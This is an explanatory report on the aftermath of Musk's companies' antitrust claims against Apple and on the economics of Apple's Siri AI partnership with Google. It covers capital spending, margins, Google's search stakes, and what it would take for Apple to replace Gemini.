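On September 14, 2026, the day Apple released Siri AI, Musk's companies told the court that they had resolved their claims against Apple. Pittman dismissed the claims with prejudice the same day, so the companies can't file them again (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). The filing gave no reasons and didn't state whether there was a settlement (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple*). Later court proceedings made clear that there was one, but its terms are secret. Outsiders can't reliably tell whether Apple paid money, offered Grok a place in Siri, or gave little in return for the companies dropping their claims.

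OpenAI filed an emergency motion the next day to see the settlement terms, saying they might undermine the claims it still faced, Law360 reported. If Apple had agreed to add Grok to Siri, for instance, OpenAI could have argued that its own deal had never prevented this. Pittman ordered Apple and SpaceXAI to give him a copy of the settlement to read in private, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that the court then refused the request because the settlement wasn't relevant to the case against OpenAI. This took less than a week, judging by the date of AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026).

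Apple's exit leaves OpenAI in a worse position than it might seem. In a US antitrust conspiracy case, each defendant can be liable for all the damages, and the law triples whatever the jury awards. Courts generally subtract earlier settlements only after the tripling. If a jury found $1 billion in damages and Apple had settled for $200 million (both figures are invented), OpenAI would owe:

3 × $1 billion − $200 million = $2.8 billion

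OpenAI couldn't then make Apple pay a share, because the Supreme Court has ruled that federal antitrust law gives defendants no such right.

OpenAI asked Pittman on September 23 to rule in its favor without a trial. If the case goes ahead, a jury in Fort Worth will hear it in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. It would be Musk's second trial against OpenAI in less than a year, after a California jury in May 2026 rejected his claim that the company had betrayed its founding mission. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer in Texas will be Gary Bornstein, who also represents Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, in its App Store dispute with Apple.

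## What each company pays, gains and risks

Apple and Google keep their contract secret, but their accounts show roughly how much money each has at stake. Apple spends far less on data centers than the companies that build the largest AI models. In the year it signed with Google, it cut its capital spending, which is money for long-lived assets such as buildings and servers.

### The spending Apple avoids

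| Company | Period | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Fiscal 2025 | $12.7 billion |
| Apple | Fiscal 2026 (to September 26) | $9.0 billion |
| Alphabet | 2025 | $91.4 billion |
| Alphabet | 2026, as forecast in February | $175 to $185 billion |
| Oracle | Three months to August 31, 2026 | $28.5 billion |

Alphabet gave its figures on its February 2026 earnings call. *Apple, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's reading of company filings, provides the figures for Oracle and for Apple's latest year. Oracle, which rents computing power to AI developers, spent three times as much in one quarter as Apple did in a year.

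Apple's business generated $145.1 billion in cash in fiscal 2026 (Evans, 2026, *Apple Q4 financials*). *Apple's capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (MacDailyNews, 2026) credits Apple's approach to AI for the $136.1 billion left after capital spending. If Apple had spent $180 billion on capital projects, as Alphabet planned to, it would have been $35 billion short and would have had to borrow or use its savings to return $102 billion to shareholders.

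By working with Google, Apple avoids building data centers for Siri's hardest requests and paying the full cost of developing a leading model. Neither company has published a figure for either saving. Apple would never need data centers on Alphabet's scale for Siri, since Alphabet's also serve Search, YouTube and thousands of cloud customers.

The comparison also makes Apple look slightly better than it should. When Google buys a server and rents it to Apple, the purchase counts as Google's capital spending, while Apple records only the rent. A small part of Alphabet's budget therefore probably pays for equipment that serves Siri.

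### Where Apple's AI costs appear

Apple's research and development spending rose by $11.2 billion in fiscal 2026, to $45.8 billion. The increase was three times the fall in its capital spending. Apple's annual report attributes the increase mainly to infrastructure, including AI, and to staff costs. *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple expects operating expenses in the December quarter to be 11% to 13% higher than a year earlier, and that its chief financial officer, Kevan Parekh, again pointed to research and development, "in particular AI".

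Two other lines in the annual report may include payments to Google. Apple's commitments to buy goods and services rose from $13.3 billion to $24.8 billion, with payments of about $5.5 billion to $6.7 billion a year through fiscal 2030. Its licensed assets grew by $13.5 billion. Spread over four or five years, that is around $3 billion a year, about three times the reported price of the Gemini license.

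The commitments don't show that Google charges $3 billion, because they include film, television and sports rights, and Apple doesn't explain what the licensed assets are. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the commitments jumped in the quarter before the January announcement, but warns that the timing doesn't prove a connection. It also corrected its July analysis, which had linked a jump in Apple's accounts to the new licenses because it misread a figure.

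John Ternus, who succeeded Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive on September 1, 2026, said in November that Siri receives more than 2.5 billion requests a day. That number isn't enough to work out the cost of answering requests, because it covers all of Siri and Apple didn't say how many requests need a server, what the servers cost, or how much of the work Google's data centers do.

An example shows why Apple has to watch this cost. Suppose a fifth of those requests go to a server, at an average of one cent each (both figures are invented):

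2,500,000,000 × 0.2 × $0.01 = $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a year

At a tenth of a cent per request, the total would be $180 million. Apple could easily afford either amount. But if Siri starts doing long tasks that take dozens of model calls, the cost per request could rise a lot.

Apple's response to computing costs is to limit free use and sell more through iCloud+. In July, Cook said Apple didn't yet have "a complete plan" for those costs and called the balance between them and the extra subscriptions "a bit uncertain" (Snell, 2026, *One last time, this is Tim*). Ternus and Parekh gave no figures for either in November.

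### Effects on margins and device sales

Apple's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products and services, was 47.9% in the September quarter, including about one point from tariff refunds (Apple, 2026). Apple expects 45% to 46% in the December quarter. It attributes the fall to expensive memory chips and the cost of expanding Siri AI, according to *Apple's new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over* (Herrera, 2026).

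Six Colors' *He admit it!* (2026) quotes Parekh as saying that Siri AI's cloud costs will count against Apple's services business. That business had a gross margin of about 76% in the June quarter, and a hypothetical cloud bill of $1.8 billion a year would lower it by about 1.4 percentage points.

The second is a delay in recording revenue. Apple treats Siri AI as a service that comes with each device, so it records part of the device's price over several years instead of all at once. If it assigned $12 of an iPhone's price to Siri AI and spread that over four years, it would record $3 a year. Apple would already have the customer's money, but its reported revenue and margin would be lower in the quarter of the sale.

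Memory is still the larger problem. Cape Fear Advisors attributes most of the expected fall to it. Six Colors attributes the whole fall to memory, which goes slightly too far given Parekh's remarks. Apple hasn't said how much of the fall is due to Siri AI.

There is no good evidence yet that Siri AI increases iPhone sales. Apple's iPhone revenue rose 21% in fiscal 2026, to $254.1 billion, but Siri AI was publicly available only for the last 13 days of that year. Some people may have bought a phone in anticipation, but a better explanation for the growth is that customers liked the iPhone 17 and weren't waiting for a new assistant.

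In July, an analyst asked Cook whether Siri AI would increase demand over the holidays. Cook praised the early feedback but didn't answer. The holiday results may not show the effect on demand either, because Apple can't make enough of some products. Buyers who ordered the folding iPhone Duo in early November faced a wait until the end of January, so extra demand might lengthen the wait without raising sales that quarter.

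### What Google gains and risks

Apple's reported payment of about $1 billion a year is small for a company of Google's size. Google Cloud took in $17.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025, so at that rate the payment would add less than 1.5% to its annual revenue. Its backlog of work contracted but not yet delivered was $240 billion at the end of that year. Alphabet didn't say how much of this came from Apple, and neither company names the other in its filings, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

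Google has much more at stake in search. According to testimony in the government's antitrust case, Google pays Apple 36% of its revenue from Safari searches. If the $20 billion Google paid in 2022 was 36% of that revenue, the searches brought in about $56 billion and Google kept about $36 billion. Losing 3% of that business would cost Google roughly $1.1 billion a year, more than Apple reportedly pays for Gemini. It would also cost Apple about $600 million.

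That loss is possible because Siri AI answers questions that people might otherwise type into Safari. Apple's Eddy Cue testified in May 2025 that Safari searches had fallen in April for the first time, and blamed AI. Google replied that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Both statements could be true, since people also search through Google's own app.

The Gemini agreement doesn't directly protect Google from losing searches to Siri. Apple says Siri doesn't rely on Google Search, and nobody has reported that Siri's answers carry Google's ads. But refusing to supply Apple wouldn't have protected Google either, because Apple could have built a similar assistant with Claude. Google would then have lost the same searches without receiving a fee. Supplying Gemini also helps Google maintain its relationship with Apple, which might otherwise have built a search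 product with one of Google's competitors.

A good assistant was a reason to choose an Android phone while Siri was weak, and Google has now helped Apple remove that advantage. Each customer who switches to an iPhone may cost Google app-store commissions and a share of search revenue. Google could have kept the advantage by refusing the deal only if every other capable supplier had also turned Apple down or failed to agree on a price. Anthropic's reported demands gave Google some chance of that, so the deal carries some risk for Android.

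### Renting a commodity or losing a core technology

Investors who like Apple's approach see it as a way to use AI without paying to build it. A Wall Street Journal column, quoted in the Cape Fear Advisors newsletter, called Apple an AI safe haven with "no big AI bills coming due". Cape Fear Advisors disagrees, pointing to Apple's rent and licenses, but thinks the overall strategy looks well considered. John Gruber made the technical side of this argument in 2025, when he wrote that the leading chatbots were close to one another and all far ahead of Siri.

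If good models are becoming a commodity, Apple has little reason to own one. Several companies are spending heavily to compete for the best model, and Apple can buy from whichever offers the best terms. It also avoids owning chips that may soon be out of date, and it keeps control of the parts that are hardest to copy, such as the operating system and access to people's messages and calendars.

Apple's cash flow supports this view. According to Evans, the analyst Neil Cybart calculated that Apple's free cash flow in fiscal 2026 exceeded that of Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon combined. Those companies have less cash now because they are building data centers that may earn money for years, so the figure shows that Apple's approach is cheaper today but doesn't indicate which approach will be more profitable.

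Others argue that Apple has given up control of something it can't do without. Cook told investors in 2009 that Apple needed to own and control the main technologies behind its products. Andrew Nusca of Fortune called the January statement a painful acknowledgement about Apple's AI. According to Herrera, Apple investor Gene Munster called personalized agents "the biggest risk to the Apple ecosystem". These agents can shop or check a bank statement by themselves, and people who come to rely on one may care less about which phone it runs on.

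Munster criticized Apple's silence about agents rather than the Google deal, but the two are connected. Ternus said in November that Siri AI is "primarily request-based today" and that its architecture allows for more. The model Apple built for long, multi-step tasks, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs in Google's data centers. As Siri becomes more like an agent, it will therefore depend more on Google unless Apple moves that work elsewhere.

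Apple's trouble with memory also suggests that buying a commodity isn't always safe. Memory chips from different makers are largely interchangeable, but Cook said in July that the main type has essentially three suppliers. When AI companies bought up the supply, prices soared, and even Apple had to raise its own. In 2025 Apple chose among a similarly small group of model developers. Its annual report now warns that its AI business needs enough computing capacity, that supply is tight and costs are rising, and that Apple relies on outside cloud companies.

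AI models seem closer to a commodity than the computers that run them. Apple can probably find another good model if Google raises its price, but it may struggle to find enough data-center capacity at short notice. For now, renting makes financial sense for Apple. That could change if agents become the main way people use their phones, because Apple would then be renting the most important part of its product from Google, which makes Android.

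### What leaving Google would require

| Part of Siri AI | Who provides it now | What Apple would need |
|---|---|---|
| App actions, personal search and the orchestrator | Apple | Nothing new |
| The two on-device models | Apple, which trained them partly on Gemini's outputs | The right to keep them, and another teacher for their successors |
| AFM 3 Cloud and the image model | Apple, on its own chips, also with help from Gemini's outputs | The same |
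| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Apple and Google, on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers | Other data centers, and a new model if this one is a modified Gemini |
| Chips for training | Google | Chips from another supplier, or its own |

If Apple changed suppliers, it could keep most of Siri's software, and users might not notice the change if the new model were equally good. Even if the contract lets Apple keep the four models other than Cloud Pro, they would gradually fall behind unless Apple found a strong teacher model to train the next generation. Anthropic or OpenAI might supply one, but they would have to permit distillation.

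Cloud Pro would be the hardest part to move. Other cloud companies also rent out Nvidia chips, so Apple wouldn't necessarily have to adapt the model to new hardware. But it would have to rebuild the privacy protections that depend on Google's Titan chip and the jointly developed host software, and test the new model on the multi-step tasks that delayed Siri.

Training should be easier to move. Apple said in 2024 that its training software, AXLearn, works on both Google's chips and GPUs. Apple would still need thousands of chips at a time when many other companies want them.

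Money is a smaller obstacle. Even the $12 billion a year that Anthropic's fee might have reached is only about 9% of Apple's free cash flow in fiscal 2026. Apple also has $136.9 billion in cash and marketable securities and the highest credit rating from Moody's. But it would have to start preparing a replacement well before the contract ended, because developing and testing a model or building a data center takes time even with ample funding.

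Apple has said little about replacing Gemini with its own models, and Cook's remarks in January and July don't commit it to doing so. In January he said Apple would continue some of its own AI work. In July he said it would use a mix of outside cloud services and its own data centers, and that it was assembling advanced AI servers in Houston.

Reports of Apple's more ambitious plans rely on unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported that Apple hoped to have a trillion-parameter model ready as early as 2026, but Apple hadn't announced it by early December of that year. The Information reported in 2024 that Apple was designing an AI server chip, code-named Baltra, with Broadcom. In July 2026 Apple announced an agreement with Broadcom worth more than $30 billion, but Cook described it as covering custom chip components and wireless technology and didn't mention AI servers.

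Even if the trillion-parameter model exists, its size is weak evidence that it could replace Google's technology. The best models have improved a lot since Apple began looking for a supplier. To leave Google without making Siri worse, Apple would need a model that can compete with the version of Gemini available at the time, and a way to keep improving it.
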